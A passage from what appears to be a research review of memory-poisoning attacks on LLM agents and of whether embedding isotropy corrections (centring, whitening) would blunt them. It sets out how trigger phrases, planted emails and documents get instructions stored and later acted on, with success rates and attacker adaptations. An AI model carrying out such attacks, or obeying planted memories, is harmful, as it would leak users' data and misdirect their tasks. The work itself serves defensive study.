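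This is how a concept-specific hub should behave. A new note about backache will outrank an ordinary paragraph on health when the question is about backache, but a central entry stays fairly close to questions about the rest of the subject. The central entry was also retrieved for far fewer than all of those questions, so it was a moderate hub at best.

The experiment doesn't show that embeddings caused the difference, though, because MemoryOS groups its entries using keywords as well as vectors, and the broad text was designed to match on both. It also doesn't link the difference to anisotropy, since the researchers didn't measure it and an isotropic encoder that recognises subjects would also give each subject a centre.

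Gowda's version of the attack did much worse than the original. Its retrieval rate was 7%, the same as chance, and it never succeeded on factual questions. But Gowda built the entries from eight templates intended for security questions, and an entry central to one subject should fail on others, so Gowda's result is weak evidence against the original one.

### Trigger phrases

AgentPoison (2024) is the best-known attack that poisons an agent's memory through the embedding space. The attacker writes entries directly into the database and searches for a trigger phrase that moves any query containing it towards those entries. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of entries poisoned.

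The original procedure includes the phrase in the test queries, but later reproductions left it out. When Gowda put it back, the retrieval rate rose from 25% to 100%. The phrase raised the cosine similarity between a query and the planted entries from about 0.45 to 0.78. The main test used MiniLM as the encoder and retrieved five results per query from a store of 1,000 entries, five of which were planted.

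The correction makes AgentPoison look much stronger, but the lower number is more informative for a study of hubs. It measures how often the planted entries appeared without the trigger phrase, and a hub has to succeed without one. Even this 25% overstates how universal the entries were, because it comes from queries the attacker had chosen to target.

The attack by Wang and colleagues removes a serious limitation of AgentPoison, its need for write access. Their attacker only talks to the agent or plants text in a document the agent will read, and prepares the trigger phrase on a local encoder. They added one poisoned entry to a memory of 2,000 ordinary ones and tested a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent with 100 questions each. Across A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0, the agents followed the planted entry for 77% to 95% of questions containing the phrase, with the highest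 rate for the personal assistant on Mem0.

The attack clearly uses the embedding space. It searches for a trigger phrase that makes texts containing it cluster tightly together, away from ordinary texts. When the researchers dropped the clustering requirement, the planted entry ranked first for 56% of triggered questions to the personal assistant, compared with 98% for the full attack. When they dropped the requirement of distance from ordinary texts, the rate was 78%.

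Wang and colleagues then examined the result on MiniLM, using 2,000 ordinary records and a version of each with the phrase added. The triggered texts formed a compact group with high cosines to one another. Both triggered and ordinary texts were more similar to texts in their own group than to those in the other. A planted entry in the triggered group therefore ranks high when a query contains the phrase and low when it doesn't.

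That is nearly the reverse of a universal hub, which has to be close to the average query. Other results are consistent with this. The personal assistant on Mem0 answered 96% of ordinary questions correctly after the attack and 93% without it, so the entry wasn't interfering. When the researchers planted the same kind of false statement without a trigger phrase, it didn't rank first for any test question on any of the memory systems.

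The attack doesn't seem to need anisotropy when the attacker has the right encoder, although the paper describes it as exploiting anisotropy. The cluster formed easily in MiniLM, which is close to isotropic by mean cosine. Anisotropy may still help a phrase transfer from the attacker's encoder to a different one, as the comparison in the previous section suggested.

Another hint is that the planted entry still ranked first more than 95% of the time as the number of ordinary records grew from 1,000 to 7,000. When an entry shares an unusual phrase with the query, few others score as high, however large the store becomes. In the simplified model, a universal hub would need a mean cosine of 0.20 to rank first among 1,000 entries and 0.33 among 7,000.

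A trigger works only if someone puts it into the query. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide it in a web page or email that the user asks the agent to read, or choose a trigger that suits the user's habits. A universal hub would not need a trigger, so it would be a more serious threat if it worked. It would also be more conspicuous, because it would turn up in unrelated conversations.

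### Stored, retrieved and acted on

Wang and colleagues recorded each stage of their attack separately. For comparison, they also ran a version of AgentPoison adapted so that its attacker also works through conversation. The table gives their results for the personal assistant, in percent. The plain vector store saves the text unchanged, while the other three systems use a language model to extract and rewrite it.

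| Memory system | Attack | Stored | Ranked first | Changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector store | AgentPoison | 100 | 83 | 72 |
| Plain vector store | Wang and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| A-MEM | AgentPoison | 87 | 54 | 31 |
| A-MEM | Wang and colleagues | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| LangMem | AgentPoison | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| LangMem | Wang and colleagues | 91 | 90 | 83 |
| Mem0 | AgentPoison | 57 | 3 | 2 |
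| Mem0 | Wang and colleagues | 98 | 98 | 95 |

AgentPoison's results on Mem0 show why storage and retrieval need separate measurements. Its phrase and false statement both survived in 57% of attempts, but the planted entry ranked first for only 3% of questions. The language model often reworded the phrase or saved the two parts as separate notes, so a query with the phrase no longer led to the false statement. Gowda independently found that Mem0's rewriting reduced AgentPoison's retrieval rate to zero. But the newer attack's results show that rewriting isn't a dependable defence against an attacker who plans for it.

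Retrieval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow a planted instruction, either. In the InjecMEM experiments, planted text that reached the prompt changed the answer 77% of the time. MemoryOS retrieved the text for 47% of questions on average, so the overall success rate was 36%. On MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18%. Three other kinds of planted instruction never succeeded, although one of them reached the prompt as often as InjecMEM's own. Tian and colleagues think those instructions failed because memory systems place them in long prompts, among text that the attacker can't predict.

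The same AgentPoison entries also affected some models much more than others. In Gowda's tests, they changed GPT-4o-mini's behaviour 20% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-2, an old model with no safety training. When GPT-4o-mini had tools such as email and a calendar, the rate rose to 48%. An attack's final success rate can therefore more than double without any change in the embeddings.

The choice of language model matters even more when the model also controls what is stored. Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes, an open-source agent in which one model both answers questions and writes to memory. Four of the seven models they tested stored the planted statement every time. Claude Opus 4.6 stored it in only 20% of attempts, and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. When a separate system wrote to memory and Opus only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Opus was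 much better at refusing to save a harmful recommendation than at ignoring one already in its memory.

A universal hub would also have to survive extraction and rewriting. The hubs that worked on document collections often contained strings of odd words, whose exact order put the vector in the right place. AgentPoison's results suggest that these steps would usually spoil such a text. Root's attack may be less vulnerable because it starts from real conversations, which a language model would probably alter less. If its conversations kept their high k-occurrences after passing through a system like Mem0, that would be the first clear demonstration of hub exploitation in a realistic agent memory.

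## How much memory poisoning succeeds without anisotropy?

Most published attacks on agent memory would probably still work in a perfectly isotropic embedding space, because they plant entries about the subject the user later raises. Suppose a memory holds "User is allergic to peanuts" and an attacker adds "User is no longer allergic to peanuts". A question about satay sauce should retrieve both notes, since both are about the user's peanut allergy.

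Some planted entries are retrieved because their text is relevant to the query. A universal hub is retrieved because its vector's position attracts queries unrelated to its text, and a concept-specific hub relies on both relevance and position. Isotropy corrections act only on the geometry, and in the extreme case they provably can't stop a relevant entry. Suppose a correction applies the same function $f$ to queries and entries. If a planted entry's vector $d$ equals the query's vector $q$, then $f(d)=f(q)$, and their cosine is still 1. A correction could push away an entry that is merely close to the query, but it would tend to push away equally close genuine notes too.

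### Changing the encoder, or keeping it fixed

The original tests of MINJA, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), come closest to a control for embedding geometry. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests to an agent whose memory all users share. These requests lead the agent to save false reasoning about a chosen patient, product or term. When another user asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the false records as examples and may look up the wrong person.

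The tests covered a hospital-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests and repeated it for 76.8% of later queries about the target. The rate for later queries ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. The results don't include a separate figure for retrieval.

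Wang and colleagues overstate MINJA's limits when they describe it as needing a separate poisoned text for each target question. In most of the tests, 15 attack requests had to serve 30 other queries about the same target. The records and the queries share a name, which is a good reason to expect any search method to match them.

Dong and colleagues then ran the hospital agent with six different encoders, and the attack's performance was stable across all of them. The encoders included MiniLM, which is nearly isotropic by mean cosine, and ANCE, whose similarity scores suggest a very crowded space. We would expect this stability if the attack depends mostly on relevance, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure anisotropy and could have missed a modest effect.

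*MemoryDojo*, the benchmark introduced earlier, makes the opposite comparison by using one embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, with all five of its memory systems. Yang and colleagues planted one instruction in something the agent read during a task. In later tasks of the same kind, the retrieval rate for that instruction still ranged from 33% on Graphiti to 90% on A-MEM, although both systems had stored nearly every planted instruction. Graphiti returns short facts about how people and things are related, and these often leave out the instruction.

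Even when the agent retrieved the malicious instruction, the attack often failed. On A-MEM, the agent acted on the instruction in 23% of the tasks where it retrieved it. An automated search for more effective wording raised that figure to 47%, while the retrieval rate rose only from 90% to 93%, so almost none of the improvement came from the vectors.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that reaches an agent's memory by email. A message might claim that a colleague has a new address, so that the agent later writes to the attacker. The attacker has no access to the agent or its memory and prepares the message using a different encoder from the agent's. Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five memory agents, each with a memory of one simulated working week. About 98% of the planted messages entered memory, and on average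 they changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

All five agents used MiniLM as their encoder. With GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, they retrieved the planted message about 94% of the time on average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was as low as 57% for one agent. The encoder can't explain this gap because it was the same throughout. Torres and colleagues attribute the gap to some models rewriting the message less accurately before saving it.

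The 94% doesn't measure relevance alone, because the attacker can also tune a message towards the average email on its topic, much as one would with a concept-specific hub. But the attack didn't need an encoder that crowds its embeddings together, because each message was tested on the kind of request it had been written for, in a store that held only five days of work.

### Memories that don't search by vector

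Some of these attacks also succeed when retrieval doesn't use embeddings. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated MINJA on a hospital agent that ranks memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The experiment used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. With no genuine memories in the store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. The agent had nothing else to retrieve, so the failures must have come from how the model used the false records.

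*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison. It describes an attack in which a single email plants an instruction in an email assistant's memory. The instruction stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, and then makes the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. The attacker knows how the assistant and its memory work but doesn't have the language model's weights. The table shows success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with 20 test cases for each combination.

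| Type of memory | What enters the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | As much recent text as fits | 100 | 60 |
| List of notes | The whole list | 85 | 15 |
| Vector search over past conversations | Top 8 passages | 85 | 80 |
| Mem0 | Top 10 facts | 80 | 85 |

The conversation history and the list of notes don't use embeddings, yet with Gemini the attack worked at least as well on them as on the two vector stores. GPT-5-mini was much harder to attack through the list, where the agent has to call a tool to save anything. Piet and colleagues optimised the email separately for each type of memory, so the rows compare the best attack they found on each one. The results are also noisy. When they reshuffled the 100 harmless sessions, the success rate on the vector search had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

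The benchmark MPBench supports the same conclusion. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted text in the web pages, files and messages that two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, read during their tasks. The attacker had no inside knowledge of either agent, and both agents ran on the same language model. Hermes copies its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to.

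Hermes saved the planted content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once saved, the content changed later behaviour in 65% of cases on Hermes and 17% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. The difference in what they saved was greatest for plausible false facts that contained no instruction, which Hermes saved in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 8%. Dash and colleagues attribute this difference to Hermes's looser rules about what to keep. Hermes, which doesn't need a search to recall its memory, was therefore much easier to poison, but the two agents differ in too many ways to attribute this to any single feature.

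### Competition from genuine memories

If planted entries are retrieved because they are relevant, genuine entries on the same subject should be their main obstacle. Sunil and colleagues added six ordinary memories to the store, two of them about the targeted patient. With three memories retrieved per query, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero on Llama. When they doubled the attack entries to four and retrieved ten memories per query, it recovered to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The store then held about ten entries, so the agent was retrieving nearly all of them.

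They conclude that MINJA would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. One pair of patients is weak evidence for that, especially as edit distance penalises planted text much longer than the query. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of other users' requests from 25 to 100, success fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III, but only from 96% to 89% on eICU, another hospital database, and hardly at all for the shopping agent.

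They suggest that MIMIC-III was different because its queries are short and nearly identical from one patient to the next. A question about the wrong patient then looks almost as relevant as one about the right patient, so the false records compete with many more records for retrieval. The small size of these stores also helped the attack, since each of the attacker's 15 requests could leave several records, and false records may have outnumbered genuine ones.

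Yang and colleagues filled the agents' memories more realistically, with about 50 genuine conversations before the attack. Over a series of mixed tasks, retrieval of the planted instruction fell from 70% to 38% on A-MEM, from 38% to 19% on Mem0 and from 56% to 8% on Letta. Storage rates hardly changed. A history of genuine conversations seems to offer considerable protection, but a newly installed agent doesn't have one.

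### Wide reach without a hub

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) reports the result that looks most like hubness. The target was a data-analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open framework for software agents. The attacker supplies a document containing code that the agent runs, which fills its memory with 100 ordinary records of past work and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts. Over 12 test queries, the unsafe records made up 23 of the 48 results (47.9%), compared with about 9% expected from random retrieval.

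Srivastava and He infer that the unsafe records occupy central regions of the space, as hubs would. But they wrote the 12 queries to match the intentions behind those records. For example, one query asks for a way to skip a validation step, and one of the planted records recommends skipping it, so a good search engine should retrieve that record.

The agent also combined the top three results from a keyword search with the top three from a vector search. Since this gave four results per query on average, the two searches must have shared about two of their three results. Keywords alone would probably have found many of the same records. Queries from people who weren't looking for a shortcut would be a much better test of centrality. The experiment also didn't count how often the agent went on to do something unsafe.

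*MemoryDojo* has a more useful measure of reach. Each planted instruction concerns one kind of work (office tasks, travel, banking or team chat), and Yang and colleagues tracked its effects both in tasks of that kind and in the others. The table shows, in percent, how often the agent retrieved the instruction and how often it acted on it once retrieved.

| Memory system | Retrieved, same kind of task | Retrieved, other tasks | Acted on, same kind of task | Acted on, other tasks |
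|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 82 | 66 | 27 | 5 |
| Graphiti | 30 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| Letta | 58 | 55 | 66 | 12 |
| Mem0 | 45 | 36 | 39 | 8 |
| Memora | 84 | 71 | 29 | 5 |

In every system except Graphiti, the instruction turned up in unrelated tasks nearly as often as in related ones. These figures come from the runs without a long history, so the stores were small. Some systems also spread entries in their own ways. Letta puts its core notes into every prompt, and A-MEM follows links between notes. An agent that retrieves a planted instruction may also write it into new notes, which later searches can find. Frequent retrieval across subjects is therefore poor evidence of a hub unless the entry's own vector is responsible.

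The two right-hand columns, which matter even more for judging hubs, show that agents acted on the instruction far less often when it had nothing to do with the task. This supports the earlier point that an attacker who wants a particular action gains little from reaching other subjects. This limit wouldn't apply to an attack like the one in Root's thesis, which does its damage by displacing useful memories.

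### Separating relevance from geometry

None of these seven papers measures how much of an attack's success comes from relevance and how much from embedding geometry. The InjecMEM experiment came closer by comparing a broad text with an ordinary paragraph on the same subject, but nobody repeated the comparison with a different embedding geometry.

The centring test proposed earlier could separate the two. Researchers would put the same false claim into one store in two versions, one written plainly and one tuned to attract as many queries as possible, and measure how often each is among the top k before and after centring. If $r$ is the retrieval rate, the part of the tuned version's advantage that depends on the removed geometry is

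$$G=(r_{\text{tuned}}-r_{\text{plain}})_{\text{original}}-(r_{\text{tuned}}-r_{\text{plain}})_{\text{centred}}.$$

Suppose the plain version is retrieved for 40% of queries both before and after centring, while the tuned version falls from 70% to 50%. Then $G$ is 20 percentage points. Tuning adds another 10 points that centring doesn't remove, and the remaining 40 come from relevance and chance. Testing a harmless entry on an unrelated subject would show how much of that 40 is due to chance.

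The attacker should be adaptive and tune the text again after centring. The experiment should report queries on the entry's subject separately from queries on other subjects, where geometry ought to matter most. Both versions should be stored exactly as written so that the language model's rewriting doesn't affect the result.

Even a correction that removed all of $G$ would leave the plain false entry in place. Stopping that entry takes information that its embedding doesn't provide, such as who wrote it. With Gemini, Piet and colleagues cut Trojan Hippo's success rate on the vector search from 85% to 5% by storing only the user's own messages. But the assistant's success rate on tasks that depended on remembering its own earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%. A stricter rule blocked outgoing email in any session that had accessed the inbox or memories derived from it. This reduced the attack's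 success rate to zero on every type of memory, but it also stopped the assistant from reading a message and replying to it.

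## Would whitening and other isotropy corrections reduce the exposure?

Isotropy corrections should greatly weaken universal hubs, but most concept-specific hubs would probably survive, as would an entry that closely matches one known query. These are predictions from geometry, since no published study appears to have repeated an attack on a retrieval store after correcting its embeddings.

### Centring

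Centring subtracts the mean embedding $m$ from every vector. The result is then scaled back to length 1:

$$x'=\frac{x-m}{\|x-m\|}.$$

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. A query about flights lies at (0.8, 0.6) and a query about a database at (0.8, −0.6), so their mean is (0.8, 0). The store holds a note about aisle seats at (0.2, 0.98), a note about Postgres at (0.2, −0.98), and a planted entry at (1, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean. The table shows the cosines before and after subtracting the mean from every vector.

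| Entry | Flight query, before | Flight query, after | Database query, before | Database query, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle seats | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.43 | −0.85 |
| Postgres | −0.43 | −0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Planted entry | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Before centring, the planted entry scores higher than the right note on both queries. It shares only a large first coordinate with the queries, and centring removes that coordinate, leaving the entry with a score of 0. In a store of realistic size, many ordinary entries would score higher than that.

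Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compare subtraction with a variant that deletes each vector's component along the mean direction $\hat m=m/\|m\|$:

$$x'=\frac{x-(x\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m}{\|x-(x\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m\|}.$$

The choice between subtracting the estimated mean and deleting the component along its direction $\hat m$ matters because the estimate is always slightly wrong. Subtraction leaves the whole error in every corrected embedding, while deletion leaves, to a first approximation, only the part perpendicular to $\hat m$. An error along $\hat m$ would preserve some of the shared direction that a universal hub exploits, so deletion looks safer. However, Ren and colleagues tested ordinary tasks such as search and classification, not attacks.

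### All-but-the-top and whitening

All-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018, centres the embeddings and then deletes their components along the first $r$ principal axes $u_1,\dots,u_r$:

$$x'=(x-m)-\sum_{i=1}^{r}\big(u_i\cdot(x-m)\big)\,u_i.$$

The leading axis is the mean direction only before centring. Ren and colleagues measured the cosine between the mean direction and the leading axis of the centred embeddings on five encoders. It was below 0.1 on three, 0.27 on MiniLM and 0.51 on an Arctic encoder. So all-but-the-top removes something besides the cone, perhaps a broad distinction between kinds of text. This would weaken a hub that relied on that distinction, but not hubs for most other subjects.

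Whitening rescales every axis. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings,

$$x'=W(x-m),\qquad W=\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Whitening divides a centred vector's coordinate along each principal axis by the standard deviation along that axis, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. For example, if the axes have variances of 4 and 0.01, a centred vector at (2, 0.1) becomes (1, 1). Afterwards every direction has the same variance and the coordinates are uncorrelated. A system that ranks by cosine would then scale the vectors to length 1 again. Su and colleagues applied whitening to sentence embeddings in 2021.

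### Training for isotropy

A developer can also train the encoder itself to spread its embeddings. Most retrieval encoders learn from a contrastive loss, which for a query $q$, its correct passage $d^+$ and a batch of passages $d_j$ is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,d_j)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and $\tau$ a constant. Minimising $L$ raises the correct passage's score relative to the others. But adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss doesn't penalise a cone directly. This may be why the E5 encoders, which are products of contrastive training, still have mean embeddings 0.83 to 0.86 long in Ren and colleagues' measurements. A length of 1 would mean that every text had the same vector.

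An isotropy loss adds a penalty, such as a multiple of the mean cosine $\bar c$. Since $\bar c$ is nearly the squared length of the mean vector, by the identity in the first section, the penalty trains the encoder to centre its output. It does not directly affect how evenly variance is spread.

Li and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to cut the mean cosine of the smallest Qwen3 encoder to 0.139, but they applied it only to document embeddings. In the simplified model, a universal hub depends on how crowded the queries are. The queries may have spread out too, since the same encoder embeds them, but nobody checked whether they did.

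### Which planted hubs should survive?

The simplified model predicts that centring stops universal hubs but not concept-specific ones, which rely on whatever sets their subject's queries apart. We can estimate how much of that difference remains after centring in real encoders, because Pathak and Sharma's paper and their earlier one, *When Global Gating Is Enough*, give two measurements of the same five encoders.

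Let $c$ be the mean cosine between queries, and $\kappa$ the average cosine between a subject's mean query and the overall mean. On average, a subject's mean vector reaches $\sqrt c$ along the overall mean direction, so its full length is about $\sqrt c/\kappa$, and the mean cosine between queries on that subject is about $c/\kappa^2$. Centring takes $c$ away from the squared length of the subject's mean and, on average, from that of each query. The mean cosine within a subject then becomes

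$$c_{\text{centred}}\approx\frac{c/\kappa^2-c}{1-c}.$$

The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, which neither paper makes.

| Encoder | $c$ | $\kappa$ | Within a subject, before centring | Within a subject, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.061 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| BGE-base | 0.364 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| BGE-large | 0.416 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| GTE-large | 0.719 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
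| E5-large | 0.740 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

The encoders differ greatly before centring but very little afterwards, so they seem to separate subjects about equally well despite their different cones. All five values also exceed the roughly 0.13 that a concept-specific hub needed in the earlier example of 1,000 medication entries in a store of 100,000. The estimates are probably a little high, because the subjects are automatically generated clusters with only about 30 queries each, but an error of about 0.03 wouldn't change the conclusion.

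If this is right, centring a very anisotropic encoder would make it about as exposed as MiniLM, which is almost centred already. In the GASLITE tests, attacks aimed at any subject succeeded about a tenth as often on MiniLM as on E5, and attacks with ten passages on one subject succeeded about half as often. Centring E5 might therefore remove most of its exposure to universal hubs and about half of its exposure to concept-specific ones. This estimate is generous, because geometry may not explain the whole difference between the two encoders.

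The surviving hubs might also become less conspicuous. *When Global Gating Is Enough* reports finding hubs that are popular within only one subject in a single case, TREC-COVID, which is a small and distinct set of questions about the pandemic. There, a hub could be effective on its subject while few other queries retrieved it. Centring would make more subjects distinct in this way.

### Effects on natural hubs

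The evidence on natural hubs is better and suggests a similar split between extreme and local hubs. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen first generated random points around a mean away from the origin and scaled them to length 1. The distribution of k-occurrences was skewed, but it became symmetric when they centred the points before scaling.

They tested a correction called f-norm on real text. It replaces the values of each coordinate with draws from a standard normal distribution, keeping their rank order, and then scales each vector to length 1. This gives every coordinate zero mean and the same variance but leaves correlations between coordinates in place, so it does only part of what whitening does. The table shows the skewness of the k-occurrences before and after f-norm, with k = 10.

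| Encoder | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.45 → 2.22 | 1.91 → 1.88 | 1.98 → 1.97 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.53 → 2.32 | 1.81 → 1.80 | 2.02 → 1.96 |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.58 → 2.15 | 1.90 → 1.88 | 2.12 → 2.16 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.61 → 2.53 | 1.93 → 1.90 | 2.08 → 2.07 |

The correction made a big difference on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, and almost none on the news stories and the questions and answers. The forum posts include 268 that are empty or contain only spaces. These have no subject, which makes them the closest thing in these data to universal hubs. Nielsen and Hansen examined the largest hubs in one case and found they were posts of this kind, ten of them with a k-occurrence above 100.

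Nielsen and Hansen also report the share of nearest-neighbour places that would have to be reassigned for every text to appear equally often. On 20 Newsgroups, f-norm reduced this share only from 0.35–0.39 to 0.33–0.35. It seems to have shrunk a few extreme hubs but left most of the ordinary inequality, which fits the small effect of centring on local hubs in Hara and colleagues' simulated documents. The reduction in extreme hubs is mildly encouraging about universal hubs, but an attacker, unlike an empty post, can adapt to the correction.

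### What the security papers tested

The case for isotropy as a defence comes mainly from Ben-Tov and Sharif, who suggest that future work might encourage it, for instance in training, to deter attacks. They base this on the correlation across encoders discussed earlier and explicitly leave causation for others to investigate. None of their experiments applies an isotropy correction to an encoder.

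Li and colleagues recommend treating a high mean cosine as a warning sign rather than training it away, because their retrained encoder was not consistently better at handling reworded and misspelled queries. That result may not carry over to poisoning.

The centring experiment by Liang and colleagues remains the closest to a direct test, but its target was a text classifier. Retrieval differs because a planted memory has to outrank other memories, whose scores the correction also changes, rather than cross a fixed boundary.

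### An attacker who knows the correction

An attacker can treat a fixed correction followed by cosine similarity as another encoder. Someone who has the original encoder's weights and knows $m$ and $W$ can target the corrected space directly. Keeping $m$ secret wouldn't help much, because it depends mostly on the encoder. Using a multilingual version of E5, Ren and colleagues found a cosine of 0.973 between the mean embedding of English Wikipedia sentences and that of sentences in ten languages.

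Knowing the correction doesn't bring the universal hub back, though. Against queries with a mean of zero, every possible entry has an average score of zero, and the variance of its scores is at most $\lambda_1$, the variance along the leading axis. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the share of queries on which an entry can score at least $s$:

$$\text{share}\le\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+s^2}.$$

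Whitening reduces $\lambda_1$ to about $1/n$ for embeddings with $n$ coordinates. The table applies the inequality with $s$ set to the score needed to rank in the top ten under the simplified model. It assumes $D=100$ after centring and $D=n=1{,}024$ after whitening.

| Correction | Ceiling, store of 1,000 | Ceiling, store of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Centring, with 5% of the variance on the leading axis | 48% | 27% |
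| Whitening | 16% | 7% |

These are upper bounds, and a real entry would usually fall well below them. They hold for any single entry, however the attacker designs it, provided the correction fits the queries. Several entries can cover several times as much.

The ceilings also show that whitening can limit some attacks that centring leaves open. After centring, one entry might still be retrieved for a large group of queries that lie along the leading axis. All-but-the-top removes that axis, and whitening scales its variance down to match the other axes. But a subject that accounts for 2% of queries is well below every ceiling in the table, so an adaptive attacker can choose a narrow subject and aim an entry at that subject's mean in the corrected space.

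### Could whitening open new weaknesses?

Whitening might make attacks that use a trigger phrase easier, because it amplifies directions in which ordinary texts hardly vary. Suppose embeddings have 1,000 coordinates and a rare phrase adds a component of 0.1 to any text that contains it. In a centred space, that component adds only 0.01 to the cosine between a query and a planted entry that share the phrase.

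Now suppose the component lies along an axis with 1% of the average variance, or 0.00001. Whitening multiplies the component by 316, giving it a squared length of about 1,000, as much as all the other directions combined. The phrase alone would then give the query and the planted entry a cosine of about 0.5, while unrelated entries would rarely exceed 0.12 even in a large store.

No one has published a test of this, and the effect would shrink if the data used to compute the covariance included similar phrases. Developers should still cap the amplification. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues add $10^{-6}$ to each variance before taking the square root, which limits the multiplier to 1,000. That limit is too high to make a difference in this example. A much larger constant would reduce the amplification, but it would also make whitening more like plain centring.

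### Whose mean, in a memory that grows?

*Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) argues that isotropy corrections are global and static, so nothing maintains them as a collection evolves. An agent's memory begins empty and changes every day. The obvious sources for computing the mean and covariance are public text, the stored entries and the user's past queries.

Queries need their own mean to subtract, because many encoders put an instruction before a query but not before a stored entry. Ren and colleagues found that on the multilingual E5 encoder, a retrieval instruction barely moved the mean (cosine 0.991 with the mean of plain text), while a classification instruction moved it much more (0.868). From their figures, subtracting the plain-text mean would leave the queries with a mean cosine of about 0.05 in the first case and 0.60 in the second. Even 0.05 is enough for a universal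 hub in the simplified model if the store has 200 entries and returns ten.

Arctic may be a worse case. On a medium-sized Arctic encoder, the mean embedding of Ren and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences has a length of 0.76, which corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.58 between sentences. Yet in the GASLITE tests, an unrelated message had a cosine of only 0.17 with Arctic's queries. If the two results describe the same encoder, passages crowd around a direction that queries hardly share, which matches the guess made in the earlier comparison of encoders. Subtracting the passages' mean from the queries would then push all the queries the opposite way and leave a mean cosine of at least 0.23 between them, so a careless correction could create the crowding it was meant to remove.

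Using public text to estimate the mean has another drawback. One person's queries to an agent cover a narrower range of subjects than Wikipedia does. If they are mostly about the user's job, family and two or three hobbies, their embeddings will still have a nonzero mean after the developer subtracts the public one. An attacker who knows the user reasonably well could aim for that remaining mean. In effect, a concept-specific hub that centring on public text had not removed would serve as a universal hub for that user.

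Estimating the mean from the user's own queries solves this problem once there are enough of them. Subtracting a mean estimated from $N$ independent queries leaves future queries with a mean cosine of roughly $1/N$, so a few dozen would be enough for most stores. Real queries come in runs on the same topic, so more would be needed in practice. Outsiders usually can't add queries to a personal assistant, but they can add them to a shared memory like the one MINJA attacked.

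Planted entries can shift a mean computed from the store. If they make up a share $f$ of the entries, they shift it by at most $2f$, because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Ten planted entries among 1,000 can therefore shift the mean by at most 0.02, which is too little to matter. Ten among 50 could shift it by up to 0.4, so a new memory is vulnerable while it has few genuine notes to compete with the attacker's.

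*When Global Gating Is Enough* addresses a similar problem by taking the threshold for rejecting hubs from a slowly changing external baseline, so that adding many planted entries can't shift it. The same approach would suit the mean, perhaps by computing it from public text at first and gradually moving towards the user's own queries.

The covariance is much harder to estimate from a personal memory. With 1,000 notes embedded in 1,536 dimensions, the notes don't vary in more than 500 directions, so $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ doesn't exist. Whitening only the directions that do vary gives every pair of stored notes the same cosine, $-1/(N-1)$ for $N$ notes (barring duplicates and other exact dependencies). Two notes about peanuts would then be no more similar than a note about peanuts and one about Postgres.

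Planted entries also distort a covariance more easily than a mean. Ten entries among 1,000, each with a component of 0.5 along an axis whose variance is 0.00001, would raise that variance about 250 times. Whitening would then give the axis a sixteenth of its former weight, and genuine notes that differed mainly along it would become harder to tell apart. A developer who wants whitening therefore has little choice but to fit it on a large outside collection, even though the result won't match the memory it is meant to protect.

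## What do isotropy corrections do to ordinary recall?

On current retrieval encoders, removing the mean direction usually leaves search quality unchanged or slightly better, while full whitening tends to lower it. Whitening's good reputation comes mostly from results on encoders that were poor at search before it was applied.

### BERT and its early successors

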